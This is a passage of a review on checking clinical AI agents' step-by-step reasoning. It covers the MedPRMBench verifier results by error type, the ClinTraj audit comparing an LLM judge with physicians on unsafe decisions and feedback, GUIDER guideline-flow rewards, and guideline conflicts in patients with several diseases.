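That estimate may be too pessimistic, because false alarms can be more common near a real error. The trained model rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in corrupted chains, but it raised at least one false alarm in only 2.0% of the clean chains. It may reject some correct steps because they build on a faulty one.

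The trained model flagged the first faulty step in 92.3% of the corrupted chains. In 89.0%, it did so without rejecting an earlier correct step, as a physician would need in order to know where to start reviewing.

### Which errors the trained model missed

An appendix to the paper gives the trained model's results for each error type, counting only the steps that physicians assigned to that type.

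| Error type | Faulty steps | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 904 | 97.5% |
| Valid alternatives rejected | 691 | 96.8% |
| Distracting information | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Unnecessary test | 2,880 | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Confident claim against the case | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Narrowed differential | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Ignored patient context | 1,264 | 81.0% |
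| Mistake about timing | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Removed safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% |
| Deleted prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The model missed nearly half of the deleted prerequisites and almost a third of the removed safety checks. These omissions are among the errors most likely to hurt a patient, but the overall score of 86.6% doesn't show them.

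There are no equivalent figures for the prompted judges. The closest result covers all the faulty steps in chains with at least one deleted prerequisite. GPT-5.4 found 75.1% of those steps, and the trained model found 68.2%. In chains with a removed safety check, the figures were 86.0% and 71.4%. A large general model may be better at noticing omissions, though it would also reject many more correct steps.

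The larger prompted judges did worst on chains that contained unnecessary tests, an error the trained Qwen model usually caught. This may be because they were prompted to assess whether each step was medically correct and logically sound, and an unnecessary MRI scan can be both. The Qwen model learned to reject such steps from its training labels. GLEAN's prompt is similarly ambiguous about steps that are acceptable but not the best choice.

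### Why a missing step is hard to see

A false statement appears in the text, where a verifier can check it directly. For example, one corrupted chain converts a lesion of 3.5 mm into 3.5 cm, and a verifier needs only that sentence and some arithmetic to find the error. An omission may leave only true sentences, so a verifier has to identify what should have been done, determine whether this patient needed it, and search the earlier steps to confirm that it wasn't done.

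The prompt for planting these errors includes an example of a woman who may have a blood clot in her lungs. She needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which can harm weak kidneys, and her last kidney test was three months ago. The correct reasoning includes repeating the test and asking about earlier reactions to the dye. The corrupted version states that she has no known allergies and that the dye is safe, then moves straight to the scan.

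Because a deleted step is no longer in the chain, the label goes to the step taken without it, in this case the decision to scan. That decision would be correct if the kidney test had come first. The prompt also told the model to make the omission look natural and not to draw attention to it.

Removing a safety check sometimes leaves more evidence in the text than deleting a prerequisite does. In one example, a man gets an itchy rash when he sweats, and the faulty step contains the claim that serious allergic emergencies do not need priority. A verifier can flag that claim, which may be why the trained model found more of these errors than of the deleted prerequisites.

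The weakness also appears outside medicine. When Zheng and colleagues tested the trained model on mathematical reasoning, missing conditions were again among its weakest categories, along with redundant and circular steps.

Besides omissions, the model missed about a third of the false medical facts. A model with 8 billion parameters may lack the medical knowledge to recognise them, and this one had no guideline to consult. With a guideline that requires a kidney test before contrast dye, for example, a verifier could check whether the test was done. A system such as GLEAN could therefore do better on both omissions and false facts if it retrieves the right document, but MedPRMBench does not test this.

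### What targeted examples and physician review changed

Zheng and colleagues tested whether more training examples would help by training pairs of models on question sets of equal size. For one model in each pair, they removed every example that contained a given error type. For the other, they removed the same number of comparable examples but kept as many of that type as they could. The table shows the effect of keeping those examples, in percentage points.

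| Examples kept | Errors of that type found | Clean chains with a false alarm | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed safety checks | +20.2 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| False medical facts | +10.1 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Deleted prerequisites | +7.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistakes about timing | +6.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Contradictions | −2.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Examples of removed safety checks helped a great deal but caused a few more false alarms. Examples of deleted prerequisites helped much less, so collecting more of them may not be enough. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that neither set mattered much. The odd result for contradictions is hard to interpret because nearly all of those examples also contained other errors.

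Physician review also improved the training data. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | PRMScore | Faulty steps found | Clean chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With physician review | 86.5% | 76.7% | 2.1% |
| Without it | 84.8% | 70.1% | 5.6% |

Stricter prompts usually reduce misses but add false alarms. Better labels reduced both, except that the model trained without review accepted slightly more of the correct steps in corrupted chains, 96.3% compared with 94.3% for the model trained with review.

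### Does the trained model read the case?

Another test in the appendix casts doubt on the trained model's high score. Zheng and colleagues replaced every question with another of similar length from the same dataset but left the reasoning chains unchanged, so a chain about a woman's tumour might follow the history of a man with a tremor. The model's verdict stayed the same on 96.7% of the steps.

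Some steps state general medical knowledge that is true for any patient, but many others mention symptoms and results that the new patient does not have, and a verifier should reject those. About four in five steps were originally correct, so the model must have kept accepting nearly all of them. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat this as a measure of sensitivity rather than accuracy, since the original labels no longer apply. Even so, it suggests that the model's judgments depend little on the patient's details.

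The trained model may have partly learned the style of the planted errors. A simple word-based classifier that saw one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the chain, could separate faulty steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.75. In a printed example of a rejected alternative, the faulty step calls one method of measuring radiation the "ONLY acceptable method", in capitals. Agents' real mistakes are rarely so obvious from the wording, so the trained model's 96.8% on this error type is probably weak evidence of how well it would catch them.

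The trained model also helped little in choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues had three other models answer exam questions 64 times each, and scored each reasoning chain by its weakest step. Picking the chain with the highest score gave worse results than a simple majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the votes by score helped in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

### From exam questions to agents

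MedPRMBench covers only part of a diagnosis agent's work. No new results arrive during a chain, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether verifiers can detect tests ordered too early or too late. About a third of the steps in a corrupted chain are faulty, which is probably far more than in a good agent's work. Models were instructed to write these errors, and nobody has yet shown that verifiers that find them also find the errors agents make on their own. The trained model found 81.3% of the faulty steps in chains based on experts' reasoning but only 69.1% in those based on models' reasoning. The lower figure is more relevant to agents because their rationales are also written by models.

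The severity grades need similar caution because a rule placed 97.3% of the corrupted chains in the two highest grades, and physicians did not rate the likely harm.

Language models also helped decide the labels. A physician's correction counted only if at least two of three models supported it. Otherwise the researchers dropped the question, which removed 1,600 of 14,981. Some of the rejected corrections may have been mistaken or too fussy, but others may have identified errors that physicians can see and models cannot, and a test of verifiers should include those errors. Voting on the labels did not guarantee a model a good score later. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both voted, but GPT-5.4 came first among the prompted judges and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last among the nine larger models.

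The reviewers also missed some flaws. In the printed example of an invented finding, two steps of the "correct" chain consist only of the words "Standard processing applied".

Physicians did not always agree on which steps were faulty. In a sample of 1,000 corrupted chains based on experts' reasoning, two physicians independently gave the same label to 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Both started from the same proposed labels, which probably raised their agreement. Given this disagreement, the 0.8-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the runner-up, GPT-5.2, is no reason to prefer one over the other.

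## The ClinTraj audit: a step judge compared with physicians

MedPRMBench shows which planted errors verifiers find, but agents may make different mistakes on their own. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents work through real admissions and had both a step judge and physicians rate the agents' decisions, so the two can be compared directly. They call this procedure ClinTraj.

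### Replaying an admission

Of the 300 cases, 96 are cardiology admissions from a teaching hospital in China and 96 are emergency admissions to cardiology from MIMIC-IV. The remaining 108 are teaching cases in several specialties from ASCENT, a public benchmark that divides each case into stages.

Each case has a checkpoint at admission and another on each later day with new results (or at each later stage in ASCENT). At each checkpoint, the agent receives the evidence released so far and its own earlier decisions. It then lists possible diagnoses, recommends tests and treatments, and says where the patient should go next, such as home or to closer monitoring. A checkpoint and its decision make one step. At the last checkpoint, the agent also gives a final diagnosis.

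The agents never see the doctors' assessments, plans or discharge orders. For the Chinese hospital, a language model inferred from free-text notes when each result became known. Where the timing was uncertain, the researchers released the result on the latest plausible day, which might delay it but should keep agents from seeing it early. If an agent requests a test that the patient's doctors never performed, it gets no result, as in the environment of Hager and colleagues.

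Seven systems worked on the hospital cases. Five were single models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the medical model MedGemma-27B, and two were workflows in which several simulated specialists discuss the case. Only the four systems the researchers could run on their own machines worked on MIMIC-IV and ASCENT.

### Two ratings for every decision

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, breaks each decision into a list of parts, such as a diagnosis, a test or a treatment, and adds any omissions to the list. It gives every part two scores.

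| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild, such as an unnecessary low-risk test |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delay that lets the patient deteriorate |
| 3 | (not used) | Severe, with a credible risk of death or permanent injury |

The whole decision gets the lowest validity and the highest harm score among its parts. If the harm score is 2 or 3, the decision counts as potentially unsafe.

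In this invented example, a man arrives with chest pain that began at rest, and his first ECG is normal. The agent's decision might receive these scores.

| Part of the decision | Validity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Working diagnosis of stable angina | 1 | 1 |
| Order an ultrasound of the heart | 2 | 0 |
| Start a statin | 2 | 0 |
| Omission: no troponin test (a blood test for heart muscle damage) | 0 | 2 |
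| Whole decision | 0 | 2 |

A physician can see from this output that the missing troponin test is the problem, which GLEAN's single token could not show. The judge can also give the middle validity score to a reasonable second choice.

A decision's validity score is the score of its weakest part, so the top score of 2 is hard to reach. If a decision had ten parts and each had an independent 90% chance of scoring 2, only about 35% of decisions would score 2 overall. The judge gave the top score far less often, to 6 of 2,735 hospital decisions (0.2%). Chen and colleagues therefore did not distinguish between scores 1 and 2 in their main analysis, and reported only whether a decision was unacceptable.

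### Knowing the diagnosis without judging by it

The judge receives the final diagnosis from the patient's record and a rubric that physicians wrote for that disease. The rubric for chronic coronary artery disease draws on American and European guidelines. It lists which tests are needed and when, which treatments could be dangerous, and when discharge would be unsafe. It also suggests harm levels for typical errors, but the judge does not have to use these levels.

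ClinTraj's rubric matches the disease the patient had, whereas GLEAN's guideline depends on the agent's diagnosis. Using the patient's actual disease helps the judge notice tests that a mistaken agent failed to order, but it also means ClinTraj can only audit an agent afterwards.

Knowing how a case ended can also distort a judge's view of earlier decisions. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in short case descriptions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Using case vignettes* found a similar effect in three of four cases among 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians. Language models may have the same bias, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not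 Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines.

ClinTraj's prompt contains four rules against this:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint.
- Accept clinically defensible alternatives.
- Do not penalise the agent for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
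- Give a harm score of 2 or 3 only if there is a credible consequence for this patient, and not just because the diagnosis differs.

The judge also does not see later evidence, the doctors' later actions or the name of the system. It should count an omission only if the action was due at that checkpoint or the agent explicitly declined it, and it should not count the same omission again at later checkpoints.

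Hindsight can also make a judge too lenient. If the man with chest pain turned out to have only chronic coronary disease, a judge might excuse a skipped troponin test because skipping it did him no harm. But when he arrived, his pain at rest could have meant a heart attack. The rubric therefore warns the judge not to treat the final diagnosis as already established at earlier checkpoints.

It is unclear how well the rules work, because Chen and colleagues do not report a run in which the judge lacked the final diagnosis. The physicians who provided the reference ratings knew the diagnosis too. If hindsight made both the judge and the physicians harsher, the measured rates of unsafe decisions would be too high, and comparing the judge with the physicians would not reveal the error.

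Hindsight affects agents too. When the researchers gave the five single models all the results at every checkpoint, the share of acceptable final diagnoses hardly changed (77.8%, compared with 77.4% when evidence arrived step by step). But according to the judge, the share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. In about half of the intermediate decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist.

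An admission history can contain hindsight if a doctor wrote it after the diagnosis was known. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same MIMIC-IV patients. The models named the right disease group in 25.4% of cases when given information recorded mainly on arrival, and in 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary. Removing the names of diagnoses did not narrow the gap. Some of the gap is legitimate, since MIMIC-IV has no bedside history from the time of arrival to compare with. ClinTraj's MIMIC-IV cases appear to take their admission information from discharge notes, so its agents may have had an easier task than a doctor at the bedside.

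### The physicians' reference standard

Physicians could not rate all 1,289 trajectories, so Chen and colleagues sampled 300, which contained 1,372 decisions. Three annotators from a group of ten people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision independently, without seeing the judge's scores. They went through the checkpoints in order and could not change a rating after submitting it.

The reference score is normally the median of the three annotators' scores. For example, harm scores of 1, 1 and 2 give a 1, so the decision does not count as unsafe. One of three senior physicians decided if the harm scores differed by two or more levels, if one annotator gave a validity score of 0 and another gave a 2, or if an annotator disputed a critical action. This happened for 23% of the decisions. The senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the others, and changed whether the decision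 counted as unsafe or unacceptable in only 2% of those they reviewed.

The sample deliberately contained more trajectories that the judge had flagged, because those flags most needed checking. A simple average would therefore be misleading. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the trajectories into groups by the judge's verdicts. They gave each sampled trajectory a weight w, equal to the number of trajectories in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. The main rate is:

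share with an unsafe decision = Σ w · E · U / Σ w · E

E is 1 if the physicians accept the final diagnosis, and U is 1 if they find at least one unsafe decision before the last checkpoint. The next table shows an invented example in which the physicians accept every final diagnosis.

| Judge's verdict | Trajectories | Sampled | Weight | Unsafe according to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 200 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
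| Safe | 60 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The estimate is (30 × 4 + 2 × 6) / 260 ≈ 51%. Using the judge alone would have given a rate of 200 / 260 ≈ 77%. The weighting corrects for both false alarms and misses, but the two misses in this example were found among only ten trajectories, so such estimates are fairly uncertain.

### Unsafe routes to acceptable diagnoses

Many trajectories that ended well contained a decision that could have harmed the patient. The table covers only trajectories with an acceptable final diagnosis and uses the physicians' ratings. The 95% interval shows the uncertainty from sampling.

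| Source | With an unsafe decision | 95% interval | With an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% | 24.3% |

The sources are not directly comparable, partly because the weaker open models worked on all three, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked only on the hospital cases. For the three open single models, the hospital figure is 63.6%, which is closer to the MIMIC-IV figure. Longer trajectories also offer more chances for an error, and the average number of checkpoints is 2.7 for ASCENT cases, 4.8 for hospital cases and 5.8 for MIMIC-IV cases. Length does not fully explain the results, however, because 40.5% of the hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis already had an unsafe decision at one of the first two intermediate checkpoints.

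Better models performed better but still made unsafe decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital trajectories, but 35.2% of those successful trajectories contained an unsafe decision. Models with higher diagnostic accuracy were also not always safer. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful trajectories were more likely to contain an unsafe decision.

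These figures describe potential harm, since no patient received the recommended care. They also include risky decisions that the physicians considered defensible. In the hospital cases, 55.2% of the successful trajectories had an unsafe decision but only 24.8% had an unacceptable one, so at least 30.4% had a decision that the physicians judged unsafe but none that they judged clinically unacceptable. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of the successful trajectories. Chen and colleagues did not rate the decisions of the patients' own doctors in the same way, so it is not known whether those decisions were safer, or by how much.

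The agents' main problem was omitting urgent actions, which made up 42.0% of the failures that physicians identified in the hospital cases. Premature closure made up 15.0%. The share of unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the second-to-last checkpoint, when the next step may be to send the patient home.

The same pattern appeared in a larger benchmark of written advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Omissions were also among the errors that the trained verifier in MedPRMBench missed most often.

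### How many of the judge's flags were right

The judge and the physicians agreed moderately on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. They agreed less on which decisions were unacceptable (kappa 0.28) and which were unsafe (0.21). The judge rated 50.0% of all decisions unsafe, while the physicians rated 23.5% unsafe.

Chen and colleagues do not print a table of how the two sets of verdicts overlap, but these three figures are enough to reconstruct one. The agreement expected by chance is:

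p_e = 0.500 × 0.235 + 0.500 × 0.765 = 0.500

With a kappa of 0.21, the observed agreement is:

p_o = 0.500 + 0.21 × (1 − 0.500) = 0.605

Only one set of counts fits an agreement of 60.5% and the two totals. The table shows it per 100 decisions.

| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 17.0 | 33.0 (false alarms) | 50.0 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 6.5 (misses) | 43.5 | 50.0 |
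| Total | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100.0 |

The physicians confirmed only 17 of the judge's 50 flags, or 34%. The judge also missed 6.5 of the 23.5 unsafe decisions, or 28%. A flag raises the probability that a decision is unsafe from 23.5% to 34%, and a clearance lowers it to 13%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians on 76.5% of decisions, more often than this one did.

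The false-alarm rate is 33 out of 76.5, or 43%. If false alarms were independent, the judge would flag at least one decision in about 94% of faultless five-step trajectories, so a physician would review nearly every case.

The appendix with the judge's own results shows the same excess of flags, but it cannot confirm these numbers exactly because it does not compare the judge with the physicians decision by decision. The judge's figures for MIMIC-IV and ASCENT below are calculated from the published rates for each model.

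| Successful trajectories with an unsafe decision | Judge | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 77% | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 93% | 76.2% |
| ASCENT | 69% | 39.6% |

In the hospital cases, the judge's rate for individual decisions was about twice the physicians' at every stage of the stay. At admission, for example, it was 45.9%, compared with 23.0% for the physicians.

The wording of the prompt can hardly explain all of this, because ClinTraj's prompt tells the judge to accept alternatives and avoid exaggerating harm, whereas GLEAN's tells it to be strict. The choice of model seems to matter more. Among the sampled hospital trajectories from the open systems that had an acceptable diagnosis, the main judge flagged an unsafe decision in 98.0%, while GPT-6.1 Sol, given the same task, flagged one in 74.5%. A third judge, GLM-4.7-Flash, flagged one in 60.0%. The last two rates are much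 closer to the physicians' 63.6% for the three open models, although the samples differ. They do not show that either judge flagged the right decisions, because Chen and colleagues compared only the main judge with the physicians.

Other studies also found harm hard to judge, but the errors did not always go in the same direction. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (2025), Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues had five models rate answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the human rating for 98% of answers on agreement with scientific consensus, but for only 70% on the extent of possible harm, where individual models ranged from 41% to 91%. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of language models gave safety scores that were, on average, almost a full point lower than clinicians' scores. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four judges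 were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty.

A good kappa on another medical task is therefore little reassurance. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, averaging 0.76. ClinTraj's 0.21 for harm is far below that range, and even its 0.54 for the final diagnosis is below it.

### How far physicians agree with one another

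Part of the disagreement comes from the physicians themselves. In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, each of which the audit had marked as an agent's first error. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
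| Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

These values probably understate how much physicians would agree on ordinary cases. All 50 decisions had already been marked as faulty, so the sample lacked clearly sound ones that everybody would accept. But agreement in the main study was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm.

Two good physicians could both understand a case and still disagree about whether the agent omitted anything. One might consider a troponin test urgent for any chest pain at rest, while the other might accept a delay of several hours after a normal ECG. Raters may agree more easily on narrower questions, which is an idea behind CliniCARE-Bench, discussed below.

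The median also hides minority opinions. If one annotator sees moderate harm and the other two see only mild harm, the decision counts as not unsafe in the reference. If the judge flags that decision, the flag is scored as a false alarm even though one annotator agreed with it. This probably explains some of the 33 false alarms per 100 decisions.

Disagreement among physicians limits how high the judge's kappa can be, but it does not explain why the judge flagged twice as many decisions as the physicians did. Random differences of opinion should produce false alarms and misses in roughly equal numbers, but the judge made about five false alarms for every miss. A hospital could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, though this would usually lead to more misses.

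### What happens after a flag

A second experiment tested whether flagging a faulty decision leads to better ones. Chen and colleagues stopped trajectories at the first decision the audit had marked as faulty, restarted the agent from that point with different feedback, and followed it over the next two checkpoints.

In one group of runs, the agent received no feedback. In another, it was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In the remaining runs, it received a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reasons for it, either in a structured format or as ordinary prose. Physicians rated 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback had led to which continuation.

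| Feedback | Original error resolved | New unsafe problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explained correction, structured | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection was practically no better than giving no feedback. The explanation's format made little difference, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of the errors. A verifier meant to correct an agent therefore needs to explain what is wrong, and GLEAN's NO would be only a bare rejection if sent back to the agent. These results do not apply to a flag sent to a physician, who can look for the problem independently.

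However, new unsafe problems, unrelated to the original error, followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the rejections. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 19 percentage points. After an explained correction, the agent recovered safely from 39.6% of the errors, meaning that it fixed the error, made a defensible decision and caused no new unsafe problem.

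The corrections themselves were probably not the main cause. A language model had drafted them, and the annotators judged that 9% introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents keep following a correction after the evidence has changed. For example, a correction might tell the agent to treat a possible heart attack with blood thinners, and the agent might continue them the next day even though the troponin results are normal and the patient's blood count is falling. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after an explained correction and 13% after a rejection. This fits the explanation but does not account for most of the new problems.

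False alarms make automatic correction riskier. The physicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, or 56%. This is higher than the 34% calculated above, partly because the question was broader, covering any error that needed correcting. In many of the other cases, the agent may have received a detailed correction for an acceptable decision. The published results do not show how often unnecessary corrections led to new harm.

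A judge should not be the only one to assess whether a correction worked. In the hospital cases, the judge considered 86.2% of the errors resolved after a structured correction, while the physicians considered 74.0% resolved. The judge also found new unsafe problems after 45.1% of the corrections, while the physicians found them after 28.0%.

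## When several paths fit the guidelines: rewards for decision flows

ClinTraj's prompt tells the judge to accept clinically defensible alternatives, but a judge that compares each step with a single guideline may not recognise them, because another guideline can lead to the same decision through different steps. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) gives an example from chest pain. A British guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and a Brazilian cardiology guideline both support troponin testing but reach that recommendation through different sequences of decisions.

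Bhatt and Zitnik call such a sequence of conditions, decisions and actions a decision flow. Their paper is about training a model rather than checking one. During training, the model makes several attempts at a case, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the attempts with higher rewards. If the reward measures similarity to one reference flow, a valid alternative receives a lower reward. A step verifier makes the same mistake when it flags a sound step because that step is missing from its guideline.

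### Averaging over several decision flows

Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER, still starts from one annotated reference flow per case. But it also has the model write several candidate flows, four in the main test, and compares each attempt with all of them:

R_process = Σ w_m · s_m · J(attempt, candidate m)

- s_m is the share of the reference flow's steps that candidate m contains, multiplied by a scaling factor (set to 1 in the example below).
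- w_m is the candidate's weight, e^(s_m/τ) divided by the sum of the same term over all candidates. With τ at 0.2, candidates close to the reference count for much more.
- J is the number of words the two flows share, divided by the number of different words in both together.

The full reward is 1 + 0.2 · R_process if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

In this invented example, a woman is short of breath and has a swollen leg, and her doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They can confirm it with a chest CT scan. They can also check her leg with ultrasound, and finding a clot there is enough to start a blood thinner. The annotated reference happens to use CT, and the model writes one candidate for each route.

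| | CT route | Ultrasound route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Suspected pulmonary embolism, high clinical probability, chest CT, blood thinner | Suspected pulmonary embolism, high clinical probability, leg ultrasound, blood thinner |
| Share of reference steps (s) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Weight (w) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Process reward, compared with the reference only | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Process reward, averaged over both candidates | 0.90 | 0.73 |

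The two flows share 8 of 11 distinct words, so J is 0.73. The measure ignores words of one or two letters, including "CT". Both routes are equally valid, but the CT route still has an advantage of 0.17 after averaging, down from 0.27.

Bhatt and Zitnik trained the open model Qwen3-14B mostly on cancer guidelines and tested it on multiple-choice questions from the same field. GPT-5.4 scored how well the trained model's decision flows followed the guideline. Higher scores are better in both columns.

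| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Rewards for answers only | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Rewards for answers and similarity to one reference flow | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER, one candidate flow | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| GUIDER, four candidate flows | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| GUIDER, eight candidate flows | 82.3 | 74.5 |

GUIDER's accuracy was 14.3 points higher than that of the model trained with the single-reference reward, but the number of flows explains only part of this difference. The single-reference model had first learned to copy reference flows, which left its accuracy at 64.0 before training with rewards began. GUIDER started from a model trained on answers alone, whose accuracy was 78.0. A fairer comparison is within GUIDER, where increasing the number of candidates from one to four raised accuracy by 5.4 points and adherence by 3.3.

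Despite these figures, GUIDER may not recognise every valid route. Its candidates come from a model trained on the reference flows, and their weights depend on how closely they match the reference. The adherence score also compares each flow with a single "gold" path, so a valid alternative can lose points in the test too. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that errors in the candidates affect the reward and that counting shared words can miss steps that express the same clinical meaning in different words.

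Two features of GUIDER would also need to change in a step verifier. GUIDER gives no reward to a careful flow that ends in a wrong answer, whereas a step verifier should accept sound steps whatever the outcome. A verifier must also accept or reject each step, so it needs a rule for cases where guidelines differ. GLEAN relies mostly on the lowest score among three guidelines, which favours steps that all three support. Accepting a step that any one of them supports would allow more valid routes, but the verifier could then accept a bad step because of one unsuitable guideline.

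### Was the decisive test the one in the guideline?

Guidelines would be a poor standard for checking steps if good diagnoses usually depended on tests that guidelines don't mention. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. At each step, the paper's agent, Decision2Care, assigns a probability to every option on a menu, such as ordering a CT scan or giving the final diagnosis, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The agent writes no rationale. It made the right diagnosis in 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, which covered 12 diseases.

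Bao and colleagues also asked the agent's model for its differential diagnosis after every action. They called an action decisive if it raised the probability of the true disease more than any other action did, and by at least 20 percentage points. They checked whether each decisive action was one of the tests a guideline uses to diagnose the disease. The agent worked through each case five times, for a total of 2,730 runs, and 1,009 runs had a decisive action. The table shows the six diseases with the most runs that had one.

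| Disease | Runs with a decisive action | Decisive action was a guideline test |
|---|---|---|
| Cholecystitis | 279 | 171 (61%) |
| Appendicitis | 179 | 104 (58%) |
| Diverticulitis | 176 | 135 (77%) |
| Bowel obstruction | 119 | 114 (96%) |
| Pancreatitis | 102 | 97 (95%) |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| All 12 diseases | 1,009 | 760 (75%) |

If the decisive actions had been picked at random from each case, about 30% would have been guideline tests. Guidelines therefore seem to include the right tests in most cases. Leaving out the results for lipase and amylase, the enzymes in the guideline criteria for diagnosing pancreatitis, lowered accuracy by 54 points in the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them.

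The other 25% may still have followed the guidelines. Bao and colleagues did not count the physical examination as a guideline test, although guidelines for abdominal pain treat it as essential. For cholecystitis, they did not count CT either. Cholecystitis and appendicitis account for 183 of the 249 decisive actions outside the list, so a different list could have changed the result considerably. "Decisive" is also defined by the model's own probabilities, so physicians might have found another result more convincing.

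A guideline test can also mislead. Decision2Care gives a confidence for each final diagnosis. In the main run, 269 diagnoses had a confidence of at least 0.70, and four of them were wrong. All four patients had diseases of the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each case a single imaging report had raised the confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers removed the report, the agent diagnosed three of the four patients correctly.

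The remaining patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the recorded lipase result, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62. A verifier using a cholecystitis guideline would probably accept both the ultrasound and the diagnosis, and so miss the error. One of the other errors is debatable, because the CT scan took place the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and the agent diagnosed the bleeding that the scan showed.

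### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines address one disease at a time. In *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025), 72% of 2,509 recommendations focused on a single disease. According to *Assessing the extent of drug interactions among patients with multimorbidity*, four out of 250 NICE guidelines account for more than one condition. Most research on conflicts between guidelines concerns drugs rather than diagnostic tests, but it is still relevant here because agents such as MIRA also prescribe.

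Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors into logical rules. These drugs lower blood sugar and protect the heart and kidneys. A program then searched for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient but call for opposite actions. In their table, 2,442 of 2,594 conflicts (94%) occurred only in patients who met two separate conditions, although the abstract gives 90.6%. For example, one rule recommends the drug for people with diabetes and moderately weak kidneys, while another forbids it for anyone with symptoms of low blood pressure.

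Suppose a patient has all three conditions and the verifier has only the kidney guideline. It would miss the error if the agent prescribed the drug, and raise a false alarm if the agent sensibly withheld it. A judge with both guidelines could still overlook the conflict. In one test, GPT-5 found only 18.6% of 97 conflicting pairs of rules. A judge checking a particular patient's case may do better, and so may newer models.

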